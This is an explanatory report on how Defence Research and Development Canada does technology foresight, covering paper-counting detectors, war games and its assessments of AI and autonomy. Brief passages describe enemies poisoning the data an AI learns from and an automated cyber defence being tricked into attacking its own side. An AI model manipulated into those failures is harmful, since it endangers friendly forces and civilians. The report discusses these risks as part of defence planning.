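# Technology foresight on AI and other emerging technologies at Defence Research and Development Canada

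## What DRDC does when it looks ahead at technology

Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC) is the science and technology organisation of Canada's Department of National Defence. Its scientists run laboratories, test equipment and advise the Canadian Armed Forces on what to buy. They also do technology foresight, the organised study of how technologies may develop and what they could change, to inform present decisions. DRDC has done this work in some form since the early 2000s and has included autonomous machines from the beginning.

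DRDC has a staff of 1,300 and an annual budget of $335 million, according to its profile page, *Defence Research and Development Canada*. It advises the Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces (DND/CAF), as well as the public safety and national security communities. Its seven research centres specialize in quite different areas, which DRDC lists in a 2026 fact sheet, *Work with the national leader in defence and security science and technology*. For instance, the centre in Nova Scotia works on naval problems, the one at Suffield, Alberta, on chemical, biological and radiological defence, and the one in Toronto on human performance.

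Much of DRDC's work is close to daily operations. The achievements in its *Impact Report 2025* include help with structural cracks in warships and advice on which smoke grenades to buy for troops in Latvia. DRDC also does foresight, which DRDC (2021) lists under strategic advice, the first of its five roles. It administers the department's research programme as well, and one of the eight focus areas in its *Research priorities* is anticipating how scientific advances may change security.

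### Why a defence department needs foresight

*Emerging Technologies' Breadcrumbs*, by three DRDC staff (Auger, Marcovitch and Cisneros Rosado, 2023), is the fullest public account of the method. Their main reason for foresight is that military procurement is slow. Acquiring a new capability takes anywhere from a few years to several decades, so planners commit money now to equipment that will have to work in conditions they can't yet know. Auger and colleagues see a danger both in missing a technology that matters and in preparing for one that never arrives.

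There are no facts about the future, so analysts look for weak signals, which are early, faint signs that a technology may be emerging, such as a rarely used term that is spreading in research papers. This search is called horizon scanning, and it is the first step of foresight. Weak signals are evidence about the present, and most of DRDC's procedure deals with working out what they could mean for an army or a navy in fifteen years.

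### What counts as an emerging technology

DRDC takes its definition from Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, who reviewed the existing definitions and drew five attributes out of them. Auger and colleagues explain each one in DRDC's terms:

- Radical novelty. The technology is new in kind, or people have found a new use for an old one.
- Relatively fast growth. Activity is increasing quickly compared with other technologies over the same period.
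- Coherence. The field has acquired an identity that lasts, with a community of people who have taken up its ideas.
- Prominent impact. The technology could affect many parts of society and the economy, as technologies with both civilian and military uses typically do.
- Uncertainty and ambiguity. Nobody yet knows whether it will succeed. Funding, skilled staff, production costs, law and public acceptance could all decide the matter.

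Of the five attributes, only growth is straightforward to express as a number. Novelty is a qualitative judgement, and the main impact is by definition still to come. Rotolo and colleagues accept that methods for measuring scientific literature cannot fully cover all five, and they look to other fields for help. An organisation that adopts this definition must therefore also ask people what they think, however good its statistics are.

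NATO and Canada also use a broader label, emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), for technologies that are still maturing and could greatly change military operations.

### From an investment plan to a foresight programme

DRDC's *Technology Investment Strategy* (2002), which updated a plan from about three years earlier, divided the organisation's research into 21 activities. One was "Autonomous Intelligent Systems", which DRDC defined as automated or robotic systems able to operate in complex, unstructured surroundings with little human direction. They were to learn, adapt and share information with one another. DRDC's three research objectives were to develop methods for these systems to perceive their environment, to act in it, and to cooperate in groups, including swarms of sensors and vehicles on land.

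In the same pages, DRDC forecast that robots or remotely controlled platforms, such as uncrewed combat aircraft and land vehicles, would be "prevalent on the battlefield of 2020". The "or" makes this forecast easier to meet than it looks, since a drone that a human pilot steers by radio counts as much as a machine that chooses its own course. DRDC was more careful about machine judgement, writing that humans at the time made better decisions about a situation and that autonomous systems could complement them. It expected civilian robotics and computing to supply part of the progress, so it chose to work on combining data and on cooperation between machines rather than on developing new vehicles.

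The strategy was a plan for laboratories, and its brief forecasts served to justify where the effort went. A separate activity, Technology Outlook, looked further ahead. DRDC's strategic plan, *Looking Forward Staying Ahead* (2004), described the activity as foresight and advice on potentially disruptive technologies. It listed seven subjects then under assessment, including autonomous intelligent systems, quantum computing and encryption, non-lethal weapons, and advanced power sources. A symposium in Ottawa in April 2003 had already introduced several of these to the defence community, and a network of people from across DND and other departments continued the discussion afterwards.

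DRDC expected the most disruptive innovations to come from the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. *NBIC disruptive technology watch* (MacKenzie, Chong and colleagues, 2003) is a 70-page contract report on that convergence. Some of what DRDC foresaw from it, such as brain implants that expand human cognition, sounds much more distant than the rest. The plan lists autonomous systems among the technologies that would increasingly appear in operations within ten years, and also among the longer-term results of convergence, as collaborating systems that support human decisions.

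DRDC's present science and technology foresight and risk assessment programme dates from 2011. According to the Department of National Defence's *Catalogue of emerging technology trend cards*, it is meant to identify emerging science and technology and assess the likely implications for defence, public safety and national security. From 2012 the programme made extensive use of R&D Momentum, a statistical chart that sorts research topics by number of papers and rate of growth.

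Foresight also went on elsewhere in the organisation. Tikuisis and colleagues (2013), in *Futuristic outlook on human-centric S&T*, looked 7 to 20 years ahead on behalf of the Toronto centre. They drew on in-house experts in six areas:

- autonomous platforms and agents
- information and influence
- intelligence and prediction
- the interfacing and integration of humans and machines
- warfighter effectiveness
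- moral and ethical issues

The centre had to plan its site, so the outlook set out the facilities, equipment and staff that research in each area would need. The outlook is therefore good evidence of the research Toronto's scientists thought worth building for, but weaker evidence of what DRDC as a whole expected.

### The Foresight to Action Framework

DRDC calls its procedure the Foresight to Action Framework. It has five stages: detect, collate, assess, act and learn. It is unclear when DRDC began using it. Auger and colleagues write that DRDC developed and implemented the framework in the early 2000s, but also that DRDC has used it for over a decade, which, counting back from 2023, suggests a date around the start of the 2011 programme. Perhaps the practices came from Technology Outlook and were organized into five stages later, but that is a guess.

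During detection, analysts collect candidate signals without yet assessing their value. They apply R&D Momentum to the scientific literature and run Delphi surveys, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. Practitioners, analysts and military operators can also add signals. This human input matters because a signal that shows up in published papers is already twelve to eighteen months old.

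Once a signal looks interesting, the analysts gather existing information on what the technology is, how mature it is, who leads the field and what applications already exist. They also look for legal, social or ethical problems it could cause if it grows. DRDC consults most widely at this stage. Auger and colleagues list subject matter experts, defence scientists, lawyers, policy staff and military operators from different ranks among those consulted. These people consider the technology in plausible future settings, which DRDC builds from social, technological, economic, environmental and political trends and trends in values. They then suggest risks, limits, possible users and new uses for the technology.

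Assessment relates those suggestions to the organisation's own mission. The questions are whether the technology threatens the forces' capacity to operate in future, whether it offers opportunities for innovation, and whether anything would stand in the way of adopting it. A pilot and a lawyer see the same signal differently, so Auger and colleagues want as many perspectives as possible at this stage too. In practice, assessment overlaps with collation, where participants have already begun naming risks and opportunities. Assessment adds a judgement of how much these matter for defence and safety, and what they imply for policy.

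In the fourth stage, act, the results go to decision-makers. The usual products are strategic plans, technology roadmaps, investments and new policy. Auger and colleagues name no particular group to consult at this stage, and they say only that the results "inform" decisions.

In the final stage, learning, DRDC checks whether the foresight process worked and carries the lessons into the next round. It also returns to the signals, because the technology and the conditions in which the forces operate will have changed. The paper gives no example of an assessment that DRDC later revised, or of a plan that changed because of an assessment. The framework is clear enough about how the work should run, but the paper gives little evidence of whether DRDC carries out the last two stages for each technology.

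DRDC combines several foresight methods, and Auger and colleagues report that a balanced mix has given DRDC its best results. They cite the foresight researcher Rafael Popper, who found that a foresight study uses four to five methods on average.

### An illustration: hypersonic weapons

Auger and colleagues do not follow a single technology through the five stages. The following example is only an illustration. It draws on separate public records, and its stages are not in chronological order.

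For the detect stage, DRDC built a prototype with the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal government's research organisation. According to the NRC's *Defence mechanism*, the prototype uses AI to find weak signals in scientific papers and follow them over time, and the team first applied it to research on hypersonics, which includes weapons that travel at Mach 5 or more.

Collation would gather the basic facts, a few of which are public in the Department of National Defence catalogue. The class includes cruise missiles and glide vehicles. They can manoeuvre to some extent in flight and follow lower paths that are hard to track, so they are much harder to intercept than ballistic missiles.

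That last fact answers the first question of assessment, whether the technology is a risk. DRDC's research priorities for 2021–22 also included the ability to use high-speed and hypersonic weapons safely, to predict their effects and to estimate collateral damage, so the department was considering the technology as an opportunity as well as something to defend against.

In November 2024, Canada and Australia announced a partnership on missile defence research. *Defence Research and Development Canada News* describes joint work by DRDC and its Australian counterpart to understand emerging missile threats and develop ways to detect, monitor, target and counter them.

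The learning stage is the hardest to find an example for. The National Research Council of Canada reports that the team later tested its method by re-validating the prototype on underwater detection technologies. To check its conclusions about the technology, the team would also have to revisit the hypersonics assessment and see whether it still holds.

Hypersonic weapons were a stated priority in 2021, and the journal article on the prototype came out in 2022, so the prototype cannot have first brought them to DRDC's attention. More likely, the team chose a field that everybody already accepted as important. That is a sensible way to test a detector, but we learn little from it about how DRDC discovers emerging technologies.

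### What outsiders can see

The National Research Council of Canada says that DRDC's programme and its Canadian and allied partners monitor more than 200 emerging technologies, but it names few of them. One that it names is computing with synthetic DNA, which a study of next-generation computing papers identified as an emerging trend. Alain Auger, the programme's lead, thinks this kind of computing could lead to new kinds of encryption.

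The public sees a much shorter list. The Department of National Defence publishes trend cards, short summaries of one emerging technology each, which DRDC produces with the National Research Council. A copy of the catalogue stored in May 2026 held 19 cards, but the department promises regular updates, so the number may have changed. It is only loosely comparable with the 200, because that figure includes partners' work and a single card can cover a whole family of technologies, as the one on space does.

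By subject, the 19 cards divide roughly like this:

| Subject | Cards |
|---|---|
| The human body and mind, including training, brain injury and protective clothing | 9 |
| Weapons, sensing, communications, navigation, space and energy | 7 |
| Mainly AI ("Cognitive computing" and "Deep learning for human decision support") | 2 |
| Methods for detecting emerging technologies | 1 |

Each card summarizes a longer work. *Early detection of emerging technologies* (National Research Council of Canada and DRDC, 2023), for example, is two pages long and, according to its PDF edition, is based on a study of the scientific literature that Erica Wiseman finished in December 2022. The cards are intended for researchers. The Department of National Defence presents them as a contribution to open science and research security, meant to help scientists protect work that could have military uses, and adds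 that they do not replace the government's lists of sensitive research areas.

The catalogue is a selection for outside scientists, and a poor guide to which technologies DRDC follows or how much it cares about them. No card has quantum or autonomy in its title, yet DRDC opened two quantum sensing laboratories in 2025, and in 2021 it had 15 approved science positions at Suffield for autonomous ground and air systems alone.

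## Counting scientific papers to spot emerging technologies

DRDC looks for early signs of new technologies mainly through scientometrics, which measures scientific literature, including how many papers appear on a topic, how fast that number grows, and who writes them. Alain Auger explains on the National Research Council of Canada's website that commercial reports are easy to find, but DRDC prefers peer-reviewed papers because it has to defend its advice to decision-makers.

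### R&D Momentum

To draw an R&D Momentum chart, the analyst turns each topic's number of papers and rate of growth into z-scores. A z-score is a topic's distance from the average of all the topics in the set, in standard deviations, so 0 is average and −1 is one standard deviation below. Auger and colleagues plot growth on the horizontal axis and volume on the vertical one, which gives four quadrants:

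| Volume | Growth | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | Below average | Brand new or disappearing |
| Below average | Above average | Emerging |
| Above average | Above average | Hot |
| Above average | Below average | Established |

In an invented example with four topics, the average volume is 200 papers and the standard deviation is about 154, so topic A, with 400 papers, scores (400 − 200) / 154 = 1.30.

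| Topic | Papers | Growth | Volume score | Growth score | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40% | 1.30 | 0.63 | Hot |
| B | 300 | 0% | 0.65 | −0.63 | Established |
| C | 60 | 60% | −0.91 | 1.26 | Emerging |
| D | 40 | −20% | −1.04 | −1.26 | Brand new or disappearing |

A single chart can't show whether Topic D is an old subject that researchers are abandoning or a new one that had a slow second year. Auger and colleagues suggest that disappearing topics typically have small negative scores and brand-new ones larger negative scores. By that rule D would be brand new, but that seems too strong a conclusion about a topic that has just lost a fifth of its papers. It is better to redraw the chart at intervals, as they also recommend. If D has 90 papers next time, it is probably becoming an emerging topic, but if it has 25, it is dying out.

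The scores also depend on which other topics are in the set. Suppose the analyst adds a topic E, with 100 papers and growth of 240%. Average growth rises from 20% to 64%. A, still growing at 40%, is now below average and goes from hot to established. C, still growing at 60%, moves from the emerging quadrant to D's. In AI, a few topics sometimes grow explosively, which could easily hide others that are growing fast by ordinary standards. In a stagnant field, some topics will be above average even if they barely grow, and so look hot or emerging.

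Auger's example of a useful result is DNA computing, which encodes information in the four bases of synthetic DNA instead of in silicon. Part of its appeal is that a cubic inch of DNA can hold up to a billion gigabytes. The National Research Council of Canada notes that the idea had first appeared in journals almost two decades earlier, so DRDC had found growth in a small, existing field, which is what R&D Momentum measures.

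Auger and colleagues call the method "very reliable" after ten years of use. They don't report how many topics it flagged in that time or how many of those turned out to matter, so the claim is hard to check.

### Deep learning in 2017

DRDC's main paper-counting study of AI is *Scientometric Study on Deep Learning for Human Decision Support* (Wiseman, 2017). DRDC wanted an overview of worldwide research on using deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers, to help people make decisions. Wiseman, of the National Research Council, retrieved 8,565 references to publications from 2011 to 2016. She used text-mining and visualization software to identify the leading network designs, emerging trends, main organisations, collaborations, applications and limitations.

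DRDC commissioned several studies of this kind. *Scientometric study on intelligent maintenance systems for military platforms* (Lethiecq-Normand and Jansen, 2018) was meant to help with long-term research planning and setting priorities. The closest thing to a public summary of findings on deep learning is *Deep learning for human decision support* (National Research Council Canada and Defence Research and Development Canada, 2023), a trend card dated April 2017 that lists Microsoft, Google and IBM as leaders, with over 100 publications each.

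By then deep learning was not a weak signal. Gupta and Dhawan (2019), in *Deep Learning Research*, found that the number of deep learning papers published worldwide grew by about 107% a year between 2004 and 2017. A survey of thousands of papers on one use of the technique could help DRDC decide which parts of a busy field to follow, but it isn't evidence that counting papers had alerted DRDC to deep learning early.

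### A detector for hypersonics

Scientometric studies are slow and need specialized staff, which is why DRDC and the National Research Council built the prototype that they first tried on hypersonics. Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022), in *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning*, describe how this detector works:

1. The team searched Scopus, a large database of abstracts, for "hypersonic*" in papers from 1985 to 2020. After removing duplicates they had 21,590 records, and they used the titles and abstracts.
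2. They divided the records into twelve three-year windows.
3. They used BERT, a language model that represents texts as lists of numbers, to find the 500 words and phrases most representative of the papers in each window. Without duplicates and common words, 4,366 terms remained.
4. They gave each term two scores in each window, one for visibility (how often it appears) and one for diffusion (how many papers contain it).
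5. They grouped the windows into three twelve-year periods. For each period they drew one map for visibility and another for diffusion, with average frequency on one axis and growth on the other, and split each axis at the median.
6. They kept terms that fell in the same quadrant on both maps, and senior hypersonics scientists checked the results.

The formula for visibility in window *j* is

visibility = (appearances of the term / papers in the window) × (1 − 0.05 × (12 − *j*))

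The last factor gives recent use more weight. It is 1 for the latest window and 0.45 for the earliest. Diffusion is calculated with the same formula, but uses the number of papers that contain the term instead of the number of times the term appears.

A weak signal is a term with low frequency and high growth, and a strong signal is one with high frequency and high growth. These categories correspond to R&D Momentum's emerging and hot quadrants, applied to words. Because the team split the maps at the median, about half the terms count as fast-growing even if the field isn't growing.

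Dividing by the number of papers does guard against errors caused by changes in database coverage. In a companion study, *On the evolution of research in hypersonics*, Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022) found that annual output almost tripled between 2000 and 2020, but warned that some of the increase could come from Scopus covering more publications. If a database expands faster in one field than in others, raw counts will make that field look like it is growing unusually fast.

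The experts ended up with 442 signals. To judge the detector, Ebadi and colleagues looked at weak signals that became strong in a later period. Several correspond to real advances, such as aeroshells (the rigid heat shields that protect spacecraft) and magnetohydrodynamics, which engineers have used to improve hypersonic engines. Others, such as "cloud", "echo" and "throughput", aren't technologies.

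The method also missed early signs of boost-glide missiles. They had been in development since the early 2000s, but "glider" first appeared as a signal in the 2009–2020 period, when it was already strong. Ebadi and colleagues think this may be because the method used a single source of data or split up related terms such as "boost" and "glide".

The article concludes that the detector found important technologies without overwhelming the experts, but needs better precision (the share of flagged terms that matter) and recall (the share of important terms that it flags). Ebadi later made a stronger claim, telling the National Research Council of Canada that the article "proved it is robust".

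### WISDOM

A word like "throughput" means little out of context, so Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2024) designed their next system, *WISDOM*, to look for weak signals among whole research topics. They tested it on 9,046 English-language papers about underwater sensing from 2004 to 2021, which they found in Scopus with a search query written by experts.

A program called BERTopic converts each title and abstract into numbers, groups papers with similar content into topics, and picks out the words that distinguish each topic. It found 73 topics. Other language models summarized samples of the papers and wrote a label for each topic, which the team then reviewed. WISDOM plots each topic's average share of the literature against the growth of that share, in three six-year periods. It sets the dividing line for growth at zero rather than the median, which seems a clear improvement because a stagnant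 field may then produce no signals at all.

Eighteen topics were weak signals in at least one period, and none of them became a strong signal in a later one. In the hypersonics study, such a change was the evidence that the detector worked. Two transitions between six-year periods may be too few to show it. Ebadi and colleagues leave the question to future work, and support their results by explaining why some topics, such as underwater fish tracking, are attracting interest.

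Some of the classifications are odd. The weak signals include "Canadian Navy", "China's Military Modernization" and "Maritime Aircraft", which has 285 papers. "Deep Learning for UOD" (underwater object detection) has only 19 papers, yet in all three periods, starting in 2004, WISDOM classed it as well known but not growing strongly. That is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth of deep learning elsewhere, though any trend based on 19 papers is unreliable.

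A larger problem may be the papers that WISDOM leaves out. BERTopic labels papers that don't fit any topic as outliers, and the team removed them. The 73 topics contain 4,819 papers, so the team apparently removed almost half the collection. A paper about something really new would quite likely be among the outliers, because there would be few others like it.

Ebadi and colleagues write that their automated approach eliminates human biases. It probably reduces them, but people still wrote the search query and checked the labels.

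### What the delay means for AI

The delay of 12 to 18 months matters more in faster-moving fields. Output in hypersonics was nearly flat from 2017 to 2020, so a topic there might look much the same 18 months later. Deep learning grew by 107% a year, and at that rate the number of papers doubles in about a year and triples in about 18 months. The analyst also needs several years of data to measure growth.

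This delay hardly matters for a warship that takes decades to plan and build, but it might use up most of the warning time for AI software that the forces could adopt within a year or two. Publishing DRDC's own results can add to the delay. The deep learning study covered papers up to 2016, but the trend card came out in 2023.

AI researchers also tend to post preprints before peer review, and companies often announce new systems in their own releases, sometimes without publishing the details. The National Research Council of Canada and DRDC point out in their trend card on early detection that much research on emerging technologies happens in the commercial sector. The WISDOM team accepts that its system can't find confidential projects.

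An analyst who counts scientific papers would miss some signals that matter to a defence department, because they never appear in papers. *C-Unseen* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the AI company OpenAI, which removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024 without announcing it. Only one outlet reported the change. In June 2025, the company won a US defence contract reportedly worth $200 million.

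To make up for what papers miss, Auger and colleagues recommend a network of experts from government departments, academia and civil society. The list omits companies, whose staff are the most likely to know about unpublished AI work. Experts can also overlook developments outside their field, which is partly why Ebadi and colleagues built their detectors.

DRDC could also count preprints, which would shorten the delay but give up the peer review that Auger values. Auger and colleagues are similarly wary of news and social media, which can spread disinformation. For AI, preprints would probably be worth including despite the extra noise, as long as analysts kept them separate from reviewed papers.

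### Can success on old data show an ability to predict?

The team applied both Canadian detectors to past data, already knowing what had happened. For hypersonics, Ebadi and colleagues chose the three-year window and the weight of 0.05 after trying alternatives and reviewing the results. That is a reasonable way to build a tool, but it makes the same data a weak test of it. They also used Scopus as it stood in 2021, which may differ from what an analyst could have seen in 1996, for example.

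They had no standard test to use instead. Lairgi and colleagues report that domain experts usually judge weak-signal methods qualitatively, and that no annotated benchmark existed. Lairgi's team built one from the history of OpenAI's Wikipedia page, with five major events to anticipate. Because a language model's training data might already include these events, they made a second version with the names disguised. They also measure lead time, the interval between detecting a signal and the event, because a correct warning one day ahead is useless in practice.

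Other researchers have since cited WISDOM in *BackTrend* (2026), a benchmark for predicting weak signals, and in *Emerging and established topics in drone research* (2026), which compares countries' performance in both kinds of topic.

Gracia (2026) makes the most demanding proposal for a fair test in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*. The forecaster fixes a date, a set of candidate topics, a rule for success and a comparison with chance, then seals the list until the results are in. Gracia tried this on medical papers with a detector from his own company, counting a topic as a success if its annual output tripled within three years and reached 100 papers. Of the detector's 120 picks, 85 succeeded, compared with about 2 expected from random choices among all topics and about 27 from random choices among the detector's own candidates. However, the test used past data, and the answers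 were known during development. Gracia accepts that this proves nothing about the future and has sealed six forecasts, to be judged in 2029 and 2030.

The Canadian studies don't compare the terms they detect with terms drawn at random from the same maps. Ebadi and colleagues, for example, list hypersonics terms that went from weak to strong, but without that comparison, readers can't tell how much better the detector does than chance.

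At least one study has tested this kind of forecasting on AI research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) defines a pattern that topics show before they take off, tests it on later years and forecasts topics for 2026 to 2028. Gracia reports 27% precision and 63% recall for what seems to be the same study, by Khanbayov and Kurban, in which 13.5% of topics took off. At those rates, 135 of every 1,000 topics would take off, and the method would flag about 315, catching 85 of the 135 and raising 230 false alarms. A flagged topic is therefore twice as likely to take off as one picked at random, which is useful for deciding what experts should read next but is not a basis for buying equipment.

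In a September 2026 survey, Gracia found no public foresight programme that publishes an assessment of its own past lists, so DRDC is not unusual in not having done so. The hypersonics study names 58 terms that first appeared as weak signals in 2009–2020, and the WISDOM paper names three topics that its authors expect to keep growing: fish tracking, a congestion-control scheme for underwater networks, and a protocol for reliable data transfer. Several years of papers have come out since the team collected its data, enough for DRDC to start checking both lists.

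## Expert games and written assessments of AI and autonomy

A rising number of papers shows that researchers are interested in a technology, but planners also need to know what soldiers could do with it and how an enemy might respond. To find out, DRDC has had scientists and officers play through imagined missions and has published or paid for written assessments.

In *Identifying Potential Implications of Technologies on Military and Security Operations*, Webb, Goodman and colleagues (2006) wrote that allied countries had compiled similar lists of technologies to watch, but that nobody had a good way to work out what those technologies would mean for operations 15 to 30 years ahead.

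Webb and colleagues surveyed techniques for studying the future. One is the futures wheel, in which a group writes a trend in the middle of a page, its direct effects around it, and the consequences of those effects in an outer ring. They proposed combining several such techniques with computer simulation and card-based war games. They thought this would take more resources than one or two countries had. They called the paper unfinished, and it has the placeholder "NNN" where the number of suitable techniques should be.

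### The disruption game of 2010

Four years later, DRDC ran a much smaller exercise on its own, called the Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) and adapted from a NATO game. In Part I, scientists invent future systems, which officers playing the enemy try to defeat. In Part II, officers plan a mission with and without those systems. *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part I* (Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues, 2012) reports on the first part, which 24 people from seven DRDC centres and four military organisations played in Ottawa over two days in October 2010.

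The department's guidance for that year listed 11 potentially disruptive technologies, and the game covered seven of them:

- online social networks
- very small, cheap satellites
- quantum science, including computing and cryptography
- new sources of power, such as fuel cells
- virtual reality and direct links between brains and computers
- unusual weapons, apart from nuclear ones
- uses of biology, such as recognizing people by their physical traits

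Neither AI nor autonomy was among the seven. The game took place in an imagined Horn of Africa in 2020, and the players had to think of systems for the decade after that. There were five rounds, each with a new problem:

1. The organizers briefed the teams and gave each side its objectives.
2. Two "Purple" teams of DRDC scientists, each with a military adviser, separately invented systems to help Canadian and allied forces. They described each system on a one-page card.
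3. Each Purple team then faced a Red team of officers with a scientific adviser, who played the enemy and looked for weaknesses. Red was free to ignore the Geneva Conventions.
4. The two sides exchanged moves and countermoves, which referees could disallow.

AI and robots came up anyway, as these examples show:

| Problem | A Purple idea | A Red reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue a kidnapped VIP from a convoy | A swarm of sensors that finds the VIP and disables the captors without killing them | A device that kills the VIP if it detects the weapon's electromagnetic pulse |
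| Prevent unrest in a refugee camp | Automatic analysis of social networks and crowd movements | Constant disturbances, so that analysts can't tell what is normal |
| Defend command networks from hackers | An AI "immune system" that also disables the attackers' computers | Attacks that appear to come from other machines, so that the system might attack its own side |
| Stop pirates | Tiny drones that identify a ship's crew and attack intruders | Stealth, and behaving like ordinary fishermen |
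| Protect a road during reconstruction | A road with built-in sensors, patrolled by people and robots | An attack on the banks, to make it hard to hire contractors |

The reply to the AI immune system illustrates what a game can add to a paper count. Publication data might show that automated cyber defence is growing, but not that an enemy could turn it against its owner.

The players produced 47 cards. The Purple teams wrote 18, Red wrote 13, and individual players wrote the other 16 after the last round, too late for Red to test them. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues counted how often each of the seven technologies came up. Most of the autonomous systems went under "other new technologies", sometimes with a second label, because the list had no category for them, so the totals don't show how often the scientists proposed such systems.

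Opinions of the game were mixed. Feedback forms asked whether it had enabled players to develop systems using the listed technologies. Of the 26 responses, nine were yes, six were maybe, seven were no, and four were blank. Many players wanted more time. Some also complained that Red tended to sidestep Purple's inventions, as it did when it attacked the banks. A real enemy might well do that, but it leaves the inventions untested, so the organizers recommended that Red attack the cards directly in future and then help Purple repair them.

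The organizers also noticed that the two Purple teams thought very much alike, perhaps because they had similar mixes of expertise and had read the same briefing. Agreement between the teams is therefore weak evidence that an idea is good.

### How the game measures disruption

The scoring happens in Part II, which Adlakha-Hutcheon, in *MAD Beyond Defence*, explains. Two teams of officers each write a plan for a mission. They then receive some of the cards, learn what the other side intends, and revise their plans. The formula is

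potential for causing disruption = plan with card − baseline plan

Someone has to judge how different the two plans are, because the difference can't be calculated as it can between two numbers. Suppose a team plans to supply a base by truck and then learns that the enemy has a swarm of armed drones. The card is highly disruptive if the team abandons the road and flies everything in at night, but hardly disruptive if the team only adds an escort vehicle.

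The result depends on the first plan as much as on the technology, since a team that had already planned to fly at night would have had little to change. Webb and colleagues report that defence scientists in Britain held a similar view, that a technology disrupts only those who haven't prepared for it.

Analysts also draw a tree of moves and countermoves for each card. If one side runs out of countermoves, the analysts have found a gap that may deserve research. In Adlakha-Hutcheon's example, Blue had a countermove to the card "Brain seizure" but none to "Burn Storm".

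Part II of the 2010 game was due to follow in early 2011, so the report on Part I has no scores for the 47 cards. A later version of the game dealt with threats that don't rely on physical force. The concepts that proved potentially disruptive in that version involved constant electronic surveillance and using social media to shape behaviour. The game seems better at finding a system's uses and weaknesses than at forecasting when it will arrive, because the players assume it will exist by the time of the scenario.

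### DRDC's trend cards on AI

DRDC and the National Research Council published two trend cards on AI in 2023, dated April 2017 and January 2018. They are the closest of the written assessments to a DRDC view, although DRDC was not the sole author of either.

In the earlier card, on deep learning, National Research Council Canada and Defence Research and Development Canada expected the technique to help with tasks involving large data streams, such as real-time intelligence collection, high-altitude surveillance and target recognition. Software could search video for particular people or changes in their behaviour. Recommender systems, which online shops use to suggest products, could help detect insider threats and prioritize defensive actions.

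The main risk was that people can't easily work out how a deep neural network reached its conclusion, which is a problem wherever regulations require transparent decisions. According to the card, ethical guidelines will be critical to confidence in such decisions. The card gives no time horizon more specific than "the coming years".

*Cognitive computing* (2023), from National Research Council Canada and Defence Research and Development Canada, is about systems meant to imitate the brain by learning from experience and adapting in real time. One expected use was cognitive radar, which adjusts how it transmits and receives as its surroundings change. Another was support for tactical decisions, which the US Army wanted in order to reduce the mental burden on commanders.

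Greater autonomy would mean leaving more of the final decision to the machine. People would have to trust the machine, and the card suggests making its reasoning more transparent. The card also calls for a "moral architecture" to guide how robots behave. It gives only one date, in a forecast that the world market for cognitive computing would reach US$49.36 billion by 2025. The forecast would be hard to check because the total depends on which products count as cognitive computing.

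Both cards also quote people outside DRDC, whose claims should not be taken as its own judgements. All three quotations on the deep learning card are favourable. Two come from executives of AI companies, one of whom called the improvements in accuracy "a quantum leap".

### Advice to the army

Priems and Gizewski (2022), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Canada's Army*, are far more specific about uses. Peter Gizewski is a senior defence scientist at DRDC, and Major Geoffrey Priems works on AI at the army's Land Warfare Centre. Their article in the *Canadian Army Journal* is informed advice from inside the department, but it isn't a statement of DRDC's position. They go through the army's five operational functions:

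| Function | Some expected uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Command | Sorting messages by urgency; proposing plans and testing them in thousands of simulations; searching legal texts |
| Sense | Analysing images and signals; helping to find targets; translation |
| Act | Cyber and information operations; voice assistants; swarms of drones |
| Shield | Detecting chemical, biological and explosive threats; protecting networks; clearing mines |
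| Sustain | Predicting when vehicles need maintenance; autonomous convoys; medical evacuation |

They think the last of these, which covers logistics and health services, may need the least work because civilian companies already have similar technology.

Their main worry is brittleness, the tendency of AI to fail in conditions its designers did not expect. A little graffiti on a stop sign can make a system read it as a 45-mph speed limit sign. In war, such an error could lead a force to attack a friendly aircraft or a civilian vehicle. Enemies can also plant false information in the data a system learns from.

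Priems and Gizewski would therefore keep people in charge. In their example, software flags a possible target and a technician checks it. A decision-maker then reviews the evidence, confirms the target, and chooses whether and how to attack. They consider it unacceptable for a "black box" to issue instructions to a person without an explanation.

They want the army to investigate autonomous lethal weapons, partly to learn how to defend against them, but to wait for more research before developing or using any. They are more open to autonomous systems for guarding a perimeter or air defence, if the law allows them and people set limits in advance, such as the area, the time period and the types of target.

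AI is most useful when it handles more information than people can, which is also when people find it hardest to check. Priems and Gizewski accept that effective oversight may be hard to achieve. They recommend simple controls, a way to shut a system down, and tests on especially difficult cases, such as a child soldier or an enemy who pretends to surrender.

The article sets no overall time horizon, but it contrasts military procurement, which usually looks five to fifteen years ahead or more, with AI, which changes within months or even days. Priems and Gizewski advise the army to scan the horizon regularly with an emphasis on AI, share data with its partners, and tolerate some failure in development.

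### Workshops with outside experts

DRDC also sought outside advice through online workshops, which it held in the fall of 2021 and the following winter with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Participants came from the armed forces, government and AI research. They discussed semi-autonomous systems, cybersecurity, and how to command forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online.

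*Artificial Intelligence for Defence and Security* (Araya, 2022) summarizes the discussions and adds material from elsewhere. DRDC funded the work with a grant, but the opinions are those of Daniel Araya, a senior fellow at the think tank. The text doesn't separate what participants said from Araya's own views, so it is weak evidence of what DRDC or the workshops concluded.

Araya expects AI to affect nearly everything that armed forces do over the coming decade, including intelligence, logistics, medicine and cyber defence. Speed is a recurring theme. AI could let commanders observe, decide and act faster than their opponents, but Araya warns that the process could become too fast for people to follow. Araya also warns of data tampering and the spread of cheap armed drones to small groups, and writes that mistakes in the use of AI and other "smart systems" will "very likely" lead to catastrophic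 outcomes.

Araya recommends a national cloud computing system, a redesigned procurement process and closer ties among government, industry and universities. Araya also calls for international rules on autonomous weapons and a formal defence AI strategy, which the department published in 2024.

The proposal to protect military data with blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, is less convincing. Araya claims blockchain can ensure that data is accurate. It can show that a record has not changed since it was entered, but not that the original data, such as a sensor reading, was correct.

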